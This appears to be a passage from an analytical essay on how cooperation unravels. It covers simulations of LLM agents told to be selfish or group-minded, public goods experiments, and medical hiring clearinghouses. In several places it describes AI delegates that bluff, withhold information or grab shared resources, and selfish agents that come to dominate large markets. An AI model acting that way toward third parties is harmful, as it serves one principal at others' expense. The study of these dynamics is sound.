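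One supplier, OpenAI, rejected El and Zou's attempt to use its training service to train one of its models on election material. The service had no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Users who copy their better-paid peers

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when users choose an agent's supplier and disposition based on results. The agents came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote hundreds of strategies as code, half under instructions to be selfish and half to serve the group. Unlike the agents in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, these competed with agents from other suppliers.

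The strategies played three games of 20 rounds each. In the first, contributions to a common fund are doubled and shared equally. In the second, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the third, players harvest from a stock that regrows unless they take too much. Players see how many others cooperated in the last round but not who, and they cannot talk to each other.

The simulation has 512 users, each with a model and a selfish or collective attitude. After playing several games in random groups, each user compares payoffs with one other user and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50% if their payoffs are equal and rises to at most 73% if the other user earned far more. Occasionally a user changes model or attitude at random. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run.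 The table shows the averages at the end of the runs, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Minimum number of contributors | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

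In large groups, selfish agents took over and welfare collapsed in all three games. In small groups, unraveling was only partial, and in the game with a shared stock most users still had collective agents.

Part of the difference comes from the payoffs. In the common fund, someone who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing is almost twice as large in the larger group. Another cause, according to Willis and colleagues, is that a random group of four sometimes contains only collective agents, which do so well together that other users copy them. A random group of 64 almost never contains only collective agents.

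Every user in the simulation can get a selfish agent from any of the three models, so these results do not test whether suppliers would hold back from offering one. But the models followed selfish instructions to different degrees. In the common-fund game, groups of only selfish Gemini agents still achieved good welfare, while groups of only selfish GPT agents came close to the worst possible result. Yet when users in groups of 64 could copy one another, 65% ended up with selfish GPT agents and only 16% with selfish Gemini agents. A supplier whose model stays fairly cooperative when users ask for selfishness can therefore lose most of the market in this game. Real suppliers might lose fewer customers, since the simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the trouble of switching, and anything users care about besides their payoffs.

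## Partial unraveling among conditional cooperators

The users in the simulation by Willis and colleagues copied whoever earned more. Real people also respond to how others behave, in different ways. Many are conditional cooperators, like some of the people in Ao and Wu's model. In experiments, cooperation among such people usually shrinks over time, but Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) note in *The stability of conditional cooperation* that it rarely disappears.

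### The public goods game

The standard experiment is the public goods game, which Isaac and colleagues used to study group size. In the version used by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the giver. If person i contributes gᵢ, that person's payoff is

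20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄).

A person who contributes a token loses 0.6 tokens, and the other three gain 1.2 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each person gets 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But someone who keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything gets 44. Keeping everything is the dominant choice, so people who chose by their own payoff, as premise 1 requires, would contribute nothing from the first round.

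*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) collected results from 237 games of this kind with 17,940 participants. The average contribution began at 49% and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

Andreoni (1988), in *Why free ride?*, reports a typical course of play over ten rounds. Participants played in groups of five with 50 tokens each, and each contributed token paid every group member half a token. Some participants stayed in the same group throughout, while others joined a new random group each round.

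| Round | Same group: average given | Same group: gave nothing | New groups: average given | New groups: gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.1 | 17% | 25.4 | 15% |
| 4 | 18.8 | 23% | 22.2 | 15% |
| 7 | 12.8 | 40% | 17.8 | 23% |
| 10 | 5.8 | 70% | 12.2 | 43% |

In round 10, which everyone knew was the last, more than half of the people in new groups still gave something. Results from other experiments are mixed on whether people contribute more in fixed or changing groups. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) lists 13 comparisons: people in fixed groups gave more in five, people in changing groups gave more in four, and there was no difference in the other four.

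### Conditional cooperators and free riders

Fischbacher and colleagues measured how 44 students in Zurich would respond to one another's contributions. Each student named a contribution, then filled in a table of what they would give for every possible average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three members of their group. A die picked one person in each group whose table would determine their contribution, and the other three gave the amount they had named. Any entry in the table could therefore cost the student real money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by encouraging others to give later.

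In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) repeated the exercise with 140 students and found a similar mix.

| Type | 44 students | 140 students |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators, who give more as others give more | 50% | 55% |
| Free riders, who never give anything | 30% | 23% |
| People who give more up to a point, then less | 14% | 12% |
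| Others | 7% | 10% |

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators in the smaller experiment matched the others exactly. Most gave somewhat less than the others did.

A fixed disposition λ cannot produce conditional cooperation. Contributing a token costs the giver 0.6 and brings others 1.2, so someone with λ above 0.5 should contribute every token and someone with λ below 0.5 should contribute none, whatever the others do. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* makes the same objection to theories of altruism in general. A conditional cooperator behaves like someone whose λ rises and falls with the generosity of others.

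### How incomplete matching leads to decay

Suppose ten people give an average of 10 tokens in the first round. In each later round, seven of them give 80% of the previous round's average and three give nothing. The average falls to 5.6 in round 2 (0.7 × 8) and to about 3.1 in round 3 (0.7 × 0.8 × 5.6). The next table compares this group with three others.

| Behaviour after round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
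|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven give 80% of the average, three give nothing | 10 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Seven match the average, three give nothing | 10 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| All ten give 80% of the average | 10 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| All ten match the average | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Free riders and incomplete matching can each cause the decline without the other. In either case, the decline is unraveling in the strict sense.

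To find out which cause mattered in practice, Fischbacher and Gächter had the same 140 students play ten rounds in changing groups and state each time what they expected the others to give. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by 0.64 tokens a round. Expectations followed with a delay, because a person's new expectation was roughly 0.57 times their old one plus 0.42 times what the others had just given.

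Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions. When simulated players fully matched what they expected others to contribute, contributions stayed level, so growing pessimism alone could not explain the decline. When players followed the students' own tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Giving every player the average table made little difference until the last few rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that incomplete matching is enough to make cooperation decline and that free riders only speed up the decline.

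The average table also suggests that contributions need not fall to zero. On average, students would give 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 times what the others gave. If everyone followed this rule and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, the average would fall from 8 to 4.4 and then 2.8, and settle at 0.956/(1 − 0.425), or about 1.7 tokens. In the simulations that kept the students' individual tables, contributions were still falling at the end, so they may actually settle at a lower level.

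### Thresholds

Differences between people had little effect in these simulations, where each person could reduce a contribution by a token or two. They can matter much more when a choice is all or nothing. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2, up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would call the first crowd radicals and the second solid citizens, although the crowds are almost identical.

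The ten principals could also have thresholds, with each switching to a self-serving delegate once a certain number of others have. If the thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one principal at each, all ten switch. If the principal with threshold 4 had a threshold of 5 instead, only the four with thresholds of 0 to 3 would switch, and six cooperative delegates would remain. If the threshold of one of the two principals at 5 then fell to 4, that principal would switch, followed by the other and then everyone else.

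Identical principals in an assurance game share a single tipping point, so an outsider who knew their payoffs could tell how far the market was from it. When principals differ, an outsider can't judge this from the number of cooperative delegates, because a market with six could be secure or could collapse after one departure. A supplier or regulator with limited money would do best to find the few principals whose departure would lead others to leave.

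### Confusion about the game

Contributions might also fall simply because people misunderstand the game at first and gradually learn that giving loses them money. If so, the experiments would reveal little about how people respond to each other's generosity.

Andreoni tested this idea by unexpectedly telling some participants, after round 10, that they would play again. Giving in fixed groups returned to within 0.2 tokens of its first-round average, whereas people who had learned that giving lowered their earnings should have continued to give little. In changing groups, giving rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 but was down to 5.3 two rounds later. *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), Rachel Croson's replication, also found that giving rose more after the restart in fixed groups.

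In a later experiment, described by Andreoni and Croson, Andreoni paid some participants according to their rank. They could not all gain by cooperating, so he attributed their contributions to confusion. He estimated that confusion explained at least a third of the cooperation in the ordinary game and that a taste for cooperation explained at least 43%.

The strongest case for confusion comes from experiments in which participants didn't know they were in a group. In 2013 Burton-Chellew and West had people put virtual coins into a "black box" that returned an uncertain number of them. The returns came from a public goods game with other participants. Contributions began at 40–50% and fell to about 15% by round 16, much as they did when people knew about the group, as Burton-Chellew and West (2022) recount in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*. Their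 2015 analysis with Heinrich Nax found that people who could see what others gave responded to it only if they could not also see what the others earned.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants. Over nine rounds, contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among people who saw only what others gave. Contributions fell faster when people saw earnings as well as contributions than when they saw contributions alone, although anyone who understood the game could have calculated those earnings. Before the main game, 82% of participants gave something to a group of computer players, which could not benefit from it.

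Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked whether someone who wants to earn the most in a single round should consider what others give. The correct answer is no, but 53% said yes and only 25% said no. These shares resemble the usual shares of conditional cooperators and free riders. People who fill in a contribution table by giving more when others give more may therefore be trying to earn more in what they mistake for an assurance game.

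Burton-Chellew and Guérin found widespread confusion even though they used the same instructions and questions as Fischbacher and Gächter, whose participants had to answer ten questions about the payoffs correctly before they could start. A better defense of conditional cooperation than pointing to those questions is that people may treat computer players as they would treat people. Burton-Chellew and West accept that experiments with computer players cannot rule this out.

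Burton-Chellew and Guérin's claim that seeing others' contributions had a negligible effect is also stronger than their data support. Contributions fell by about 1 percentage point a round among people who saw nothing and by 1.9 among people who saw what others gave. The 95% range for this difference runs from a decline 0.45 points slower among those who saw contributions to one 2.17 points faster. The experiment therefore could not rule out that seeing contributions triples the speed of decline.

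Neither learning nor reciprocity explains all the evidence. Learning alone doesn't explain why people in fixed groups start giving again after a restart, and reciprocity doesn't explain why people give to computers. Andreozzi and colleagues found that changing expectations alone don't explain the decline in giving, because people also become less willing to match others' contributions as they gain experience. The learning view still has support in more recent work. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) builds on the idea that people eventually learn to defect when defecting pays best.

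### What slows the decline

If free riders drag contributions down, cooperators should do better in groups of their own. In 2005 Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni grouped people with others who had contributed similar amounts in an earlier game. Groups of high contributors then cooperated much more than groups formed at random. In the example with ten people, removing the three free riders raises the average in round 5 from 1.0 to 4.1 tokens. But if the remaining members still give 80% of the average, contributions continue to fall, though more slowly.

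Punishment can make free riding less profitable. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), people could pay to reduce other group members' earnings. They punished free riders heavily, even though this cost them money and brought them no material benefit. The further someone fell below the group's standard, the more they were punished. Contributions rose as a result.

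An invented example shows what punishment costs the group. Someone who keeps all 20 tokens in the four-person game gains 12, so a fine of slightly more than 12 makes contributing the better choice. If each token of fine costs the punishers a third of a token, the group loses about 16 tokens. When the free rider then contributes 20 tokens, the group gains 12 in each round. The punishment therefore lowers total earnings if the game ends after one more round and raises them if it lasts for two or more. Experiments by Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton (2008) fit this pattern, with punishment paying off for groups over 50 rounds but not over 10.

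Punishers also face a dilemma, because each would rather someone else paid to punish. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter reported that participants in some cities punished people who gave more than they did, as well as free riders. Criticism is cheaper than fines, but the 2024 study found that it sustains cooperation less well.

### From contributions to delegates

A principal who withholds business from users of self-serving delegates also pays to punish them. But principals choose delegates under different conditions from those in the laboratory, and the differences affect how fast and how far cooperation declines.

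Principals may keep a delegate for months or years, whereas participants in these games choose again every few minutes. Suppose that each month a random tenth of principals reconsider, and that those who do behave like the group with seven partial matchers and three free riders. The average then falls by 4.4% a month instead of 44% a round, so it takes about 13 months, rather than one round, to fall from 10 to 5.6. The end point is the same unless something else changes the market first.

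If principals choose only once, no chain can develop. Their choices then depend on what they expect others to do, and the first rounds of public goods games suggest that cooperation would be partial from the start. Raising the benefits of cooperation may not increase it much. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) reports that doubling the return on a contributed token from 0.4 to 0.8 barely changed average contributions in a one-time choice.

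Some suppliers may let principals adjust a delegate's disposition gradually, which makes partial matching possible. A steady decline in λ can then produce a sudden change in behaviour. In the example with two self-driving cars, a car leaves the autobahn to the other only if its λ is above one third. If both passengers start with a λ of 0.5 and then twice choose 80% of the previous average, λ falls to 0.4 and then to 0.32. The first reduction doesn't affect which roads the cars take, but after the second, both take the autobahn.

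Principals often can't see which delegates others have chosen, so conditional cooperators must guess. This probably slows the decline in cooperation, as it seems to have done among Burton-Chellew and Guérin's participants who received no feedback. The outcome then depends more on principals' initial beliefs. Principals who expect others to choose ruthless delegates will choose one themselves and may never discover that they were wrong. Secrecy also makes it hard to group considerate principals together or to punish the others.

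Finally, principals may judge a delegate by its results without asking how anyone else behaved. How fast they learn depends on how much their own choice affects those results. Burton-Chellew and West measure this effect as the share of a person's range of possible payoffs that the person controls. In the four-person game, a player's own choice can change their payoff by 12 tokens and the others' choices can change it by 24, so each player controls a third of the range. Each of the ten principals controls a quarter, because their own choice changes their payoff by 3 and the other nine can lower it by up to 9.

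In black-box games where players controlled 43% of the range, contributions fell from 46% to 15% in 16 rounds. Where they controlled only 11% or 12%, contributions were still about 50% after 16 rounds but fell to around 30% in games that lasted 40 rounds. Individual principals in a large market may therefore take a long time to notice that a self-serving delegate pays more. Published comparisons of earnings would help them notice sooner, since across the 237 games contributions generally fell faster when players could see what others in their group earned.

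Learning from results leads principals to self-serving delegates only where such delegates earn more. In ten games where a contributed token returned more than it cost, people started by giving about 66%, and contributions tended to rise slowly. In a dilemma, however, learning from results can undo cooperation even in a group of considerate principals, because the first one to switch to a self-serving delegate earns more than before. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017) likewise found in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* that people who knew how their own payoffs worked cooperated less in the long run.

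How far cooperation unravels also depends on whom principals compare themselves with. Within a single group, the free rider always earns the most, so copying the most successful member spreads free riding. Comparing across groups can preserve some cooperation, as in the small groups that Willis and colleagues simulated.

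## Hiring markets that moved ever earlier, and the clearinghouses that stopped it

Public goods experiments follow cooperation for an hour or a few weeks, but some hiring markets have unraveled over decades as employers competed by making offers slightly earlier than their rivals. A few of these markets recovered, so they show which rules can stop unraveling.

### Hospitals that hired two years ahead

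Around 1900, US medical graduates began to take internships, which gave them training and gave hospitals cheap labour. Hospitals had more places than graduates to fill them, and one way to compete was to sign up students before other hospitals did. The economist Alvin Roth describes the race that followed in *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (1984). In 1926 Presbyterian Hospital in New York announced that it would wait until April of the students' final year and hoped that others would do the same, but it soon gave up. By 1939 hospitals made most appointments around Christmas of the final year, and by 1944 they were hiring two years before the internship began.

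The hospitals disliked hiring so early because they had to choose interns without knowing their final grades. But if one hospital waited alone, its rivals would take the students it wanted.

The medical schools stopped the race in 1945 by agreeing not to release transcripts or letters of reference before the end of the third year. They could keep to the agreement because the race disrupted their teaching and they gained nothing by helping a hospital to hire early. But they had to act together. The New York schools had tried it alone a year earlier and given up when they found that hospitals in two neighbouring cities were filling all their internships before the end of the third year.

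The next problem was that a student with an offer from her third choice and a place on her second choice's waiting list would delay her answer as long as she could. Hospitals gave students ten days to decide in 1945, but by 1949 they would not accept even a 12-hour wait. Hospitals could file telegrams in advance for delivery at 12:01 a.m. and demand an immediate answer.

In 1951 the hospitals and schools began using a clearinghouse, a central body that collects both sides' preferences and matches everyone at one time. Students and hospitals still interviewed each other, but they then submitted ranked lists instead of making and answering offers. Although joining was voluntary, over 95% of eligible students and hospitals took part in the first years. The schools' embargo had already ended the race to hire early, and the clearinghouse ended the last-minute chaos.

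### What early hiring costs

*Jumping the Gun* (Roth and Xing, 1994) describes similar races in several dozen markets, including those for Japanese university graduates and for teams in American college football's postseason games. The organisers of those games invited teams before the season ended, so they risked missing the teams that finished best.

Early hiring also makes a market thin, meaning that few employers and candidates are available at the same time. Candidates often face "exploding" offers, which they must accept or refuse before they can see any others.

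Setting a common date seldom solves the problem. If an employer's first choice takes all the permitted time to say no, the employer's next dozen candidates may already have accepted other jobs. So the following year, the employer presses candidates for an answer before the official date.

Federal judges, who compete to hire top law graduates as clerks, have repeatedly tried fixed hiring dates. *Unraveling and Judge Productivity in the Market for Federal Judicial Law Clerks* (Chen, He and Yamashita, 2023) lists agreements from 1983, 1986, 1990 and 2005, all of which failed. Some judges interviewed students early even after agreeing to wait. In 2018 judges began another plan, under which participating judges would not hire students before the end of their second year.

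The law professor George Priest, in *Reexamining the Market for Judicial Clerks and other Assortative Markets*, denies that the race to hire early is a market failure. He argues that judges compete by offering jobs sooner because they can't raise clerks' pay. This may explain why judges hire early, but it can't explain every case, because Roth and Xing found the same race among large law firms, which are free to raise salaries. Competing this way also has a serious drawback, because employers know less about the people they hire.

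Private equity firms, which buy and resell companies, recruit junior bankers long before the new jobs start. In June 2025 JPMorgan warned its incoming analysts that it would dismiss anyone who accepted a job elsewhere within their first 18 months. Like the medical schools, the bank suffers from the race to hire early and has no reason to speed it up. But if other banks don't make the same threat, private equity firms can recruit from them instead, as hospitals near New York did when the city's schools acted alone. Analysts may also accept early offers in secret, whereas a medical school could withhold transcripts.

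### Why early offers lead to more early offers

Roth called the hospitals' race a prisoner's dilemma with many players, because each wanted to hire slightly before its competitors. *Strategic complementarities and unraveling in matching markets* (Echenique and Pereyra, 2016) proposes a model in which early hiring becomes more attractive as other hospitals do it, but is not a dominant choice for every hospital.

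In a simple example, ten hospitals each hire one of ten students, and each hospital and student has a different quality from 1 to 10 that nobody knows until the final year. A match is worth the hospital's quality times the student's. If everyone waits, the best hospital hires the best student, the second-best hires the second-best, and so on, so the average match is worth (1² + 2² + … + 10²)/10 = 38.5. A hospital that hires early gets a random student, so its match is worth 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25 on average.

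Early pairs form at random, so a strong student may leave with a weak hospital. This lowers the average value of waiting for everyone else:

| Other hospitals that hire early | Average value of waiting | Average value of hiring early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.5 | 30.25 |
| 5 | 37.0 | 30.25 |
| 8 | 33.6 | 30.25 |
| 9 | 30.25 | 30.25 |

On these figures, no hospital gains by hiring early. But Echenique and Pereyra assume that hospitals also prefer to hire sooner, some more than others. Suppose the ten hospitals value a late match at 5%, 15%, 25% and so on, up to 95% of its full worth. The eight least patient hire early whatever the others do, because waiting is worth at most 0.75 × 38.5 = 28.9 to them, less than the 30.25 from hiring early. The ninth would wait if everyone else did, because waiting would then be worth 0.85 × 38.5 = 32.7 to it. But once the other eight hire early, waiting is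 worth only 0.85 × 33.6 = 28.6, so the ninth hires early too, and then so does the tenth.

Echenique and Pereyra treat each hospital's patience as random and private. They prove that with ten or fewer hospitals, all hire early in the only symmetric equilibrium. In larger markets, each hires early with probability at least three quarters. These results depend heavily on the assumption that many hospitals are very impatient, although real hospitals said they preferred late appointments. If ten hospitals all valued a late match at 80% of its worth, they could all wait, as in an assurance game. But once four hired early, the others would do better to hire early too.

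In some real markets, hiring stays late without special rules. Roth and Xing give the example of the market for new economics professors. This is easier to explain if waiting is better as long as others wait than if hiring early is always better.

### How deferred acceptance works

To reliably keep employers from hiring early, a clearinghouse must usually produce a stable matching. A matching is stable if everyone finds their match acceptable and no hospital and student would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

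The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1962 that a stable matching always exists, using a procedure called deferred acceptance. By then, the American clearinghouse had used an equivalent procedure for ten years. The next example has three students and three hospitals with one place each, and is adapted from Roth (2007), *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*.

| Hospital | Its ranking | Student | Her ranking |
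|---|---|---|---|
| A | Y, X, Z | X | A, B, C |
| B | X, Y, Z | Y | C, A, B |
| C | X, Y, Z | Z | A, B, C |

Each hospital makes an offer to its first choice. Each student holds the best offer so far, without accepting it, and refuses the others. After a refusal, the hospital makes an offer to the next student on its list.

1. A makes an offer to Y, while B and C make offers to X. X keeps B's offer and refuses C.
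2. C tries Y, who prefers C and refuses A.
3. A tries X, who prefers A and refuses B.
4. B tries Y, who refuses because she prefers C.
5. B tries Z, who keeps the offer.

No hospital has any more offers to make, so the students accept the ones they hold. A gets X, B gets Z and C gets Y. B would prefer X or Y, but both have already refused B for hospitals they like better. The same is true of any hospital that wants another hospital's student, so the result is stable.

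Birmingham, in England, used a different procedure, which multiplied the ranks each side gave the other and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. In the example, four pairs have a product of 2. Birmingham broke such ties in the hospital's favour, so A would get Y and B would get X, leaving C with Z. This matching is unstable, because C prefers Y to Z, and Y prefers C to A. If C and Y had agreed beforehand to rank each other first, their product would have been 1 and the procedure would have matched them. An unstable clearinghouse therefore gives people a reason to make private deals before it runs.

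### British regions and a laboratory test

In the late 1960s, British hospitals were hiring students a year and a half before graduation, and several regions set up clearinghouses to stop the early hiring. *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry-Level Labor Markets*, published in 1991, used the histories of seven regional markets to test whether stability matters. According to a summary by Roth (2018), the stable procedures in Cardiff and Edinburgh lasted, while unstable ones in Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield did not. Edinburgh is the most informative case because it abandoned an unstable procedure dating from 1967 before adopting the stable one in 1969.

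Taking part was compulsory in Britain, but students and hospitals still made private deals. Kagel and Roth (2000), in *The Dynamics of Reorganization in Matching Markets*, report that by 1981, 80% of the preferences submitted in Newcastle named only one choice, which was mutual. The students and hospitals had evidently agreed in advance. Newcastle's rule was almost the same as Birmingham's.

Stability alone doesn't determine whether a procedure survives. Some unstable procedures survived, and in 1995 Vancouver law firms left a stable one. Regions also differed in ways that nobody could control for, so Kagel and Roth compared stable and unstable procedures in a laboratory.

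Each session had six "firms" and six "workers". Half of them were worth about $15 to a partner and half about $5. A firm could make one offer in each of three periods. Matching cost each partner $2 in the first period, $1 in the second and nothing in the last. Participants played ten markets without a clearinghouse, then 15 with one in the last period. Three sessions used deferred acceptance and three used Newcastle's rule.

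The total cost of early matching rose from $5.46 to $7.74 per market before the clearinghouses opened. In the final five markets, it averaged $1.74 with deferred acceptance and $6.14 with Newcastle's rule. The cost fell gradually under deferred acceptance. At first many participants still tried to match early, but those who failed used the clearinghouse and found that it served them well.

Almost all the difference came from the desirable participants. Newcastle's rule gave 14% of them an undesirable partner, compared with 3% under deferred acceptance, so they kept making early deals to avoid that risk. Less desirable participants mostly waited under either procedure.

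### A clearinghouse that collapsed and returned

US hospitals that train gastroenterologists had a stable clearinghouse from 1986. *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Market* (Niederle and Roth, 2005) describes how it failed. In 1996 the specialty reduced its training positions, and the number of applicants unexpectedly fell even more, leaving 0.9 applicants per position. Programs withdrew 16% of their positions from the clearinghouse the next year and 60% the year after. Only 14 positions were left in the clearinghouse in 1999, compared with about 300 in 1996.

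Applicants soon outnumbered positions again, but programs kept leaving even though the original cause was gone. This is good evidence of a chain reaction. Each withdrawal left applicants with less to gain by waiting, which made it easier for programs to fill positions with early offers.

*The collapse of a medical labor clearinghouse* (McKinney, Niederle and Roth, 2004) found that, in laboratory markets, a sudden shortage of applicants broke the clearinghouse only if firms noticed it before workers did. Workers who knew they were scarce refused early offers and waited, while those who did not know accepted them.

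After the collapse, interviews moved earlier again, and young doctors became more likely to stay at the hospital where they already worked. The clearinghouse returned in 2006 with the *Resolution Regarding Gastroenterology Fellowship Applicants*, which lets applicants resign an early offer they have accepted and enter the clearinghouse. A program that pressures someone into accepting can therefore no longer be sure of keeping them.

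In a survey after the second year, Niederle, Proctor and Roth (2008), in *The Gastroenterology Fellowship Match*, found that 61 of 68 programs had taken part. The date by which half of all programs had started interviewing moved from October, just before the clearinghouse returned, to February. The clearinghouse was still working in 2026, when programs filled 755 positions and only four programs had unfilled ones, according to Becker's ASC's *2026 gastroenterology fellowship match*. The specialty's professional societies still urge every program to join, and one of them, the ACG, warns that success depends on sustained participation.

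### What a similar remedy for delegates would need

A clearinghouse for delegates could be a register that admits only delegates proven to be cooperative, or a platform that collects principals' preferences and settles their deals by a fixed procedure. Either would need to make joining worthwhile once enough others had joined. In one version of the ten-principal example, cooperative delegates skip some checks on one another. If only register members could do this, a register that opened with eight members would keep them, but one that opened with five would lose them all. Niederle and Roth likewise conclude that a medical clearinghouse needs a large share of programs from the start. Without such a benefit, members would always do better by leaving, and the register would need penalties to survive.

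Deals outside the clearinghouse must also lose their advantage. A right to cancel, like the one gastroenterology applicants received, could remove that advantage in the folding bike sale. If the buyer's delegate demanded the $30 repair after the price was fixed, the seller, who gains only $20 from the sale, would cancel. The buyer would then lose a $20 gain by trying to save $10, so even a delegate with λ = 0 would not make the demand.

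Finally, no pair should be able to do better by leaving together. Principals with highly capable delegates would be the hardest to keep, like the desirable participants in the laboratory. In Project Deal, a stronger model earned sellers $2.68 more per item. A platform that set prices as if all agents were equally skilled would remove that gain, and those sellers could look for buyers elsewhere.

The comparison fails because delegates differ in how they behave, whereas hospitals differed in when they hired. Once a hospital has filled its places through a clearinghouse, it has nothing to gain from an early offer that year. A delegate can join a register and still bluff or withhold information in every deal it makes. To prevent this, the organisers would have to monitor its behaviour or take over the bargaining. Even then, its principal might misstate what a deal is worth. Roth proved that no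 stable matching procedure makes honesty the best choice for everyone in all circumstances.

Hiring early also requires a student's agreement, so a clearinghouse can prevent it by producing a stable match, in which no employer and student have a reason to deal privately. Stability doesn't prevent deals that benefit both sides at an outsider's expense, or harm that one party can do alone, as when a delegate reserves every restaurant table in town.

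A clearinghouse can make people suspect its members of colluding. In 2002 three former residents sued the medical clearinghouse and the hospitals that used it, accusing them of conspiring to hold down wages. Niederle and Roth found that specialties with a clearinghouse paid no less than those without one, and in 2004 Congress passed a law confirming that such matching does not violate antitrust rules. Suppliers that agreed to sell only considerate delegates might face a similar lawsuit, without such a law to protect them.
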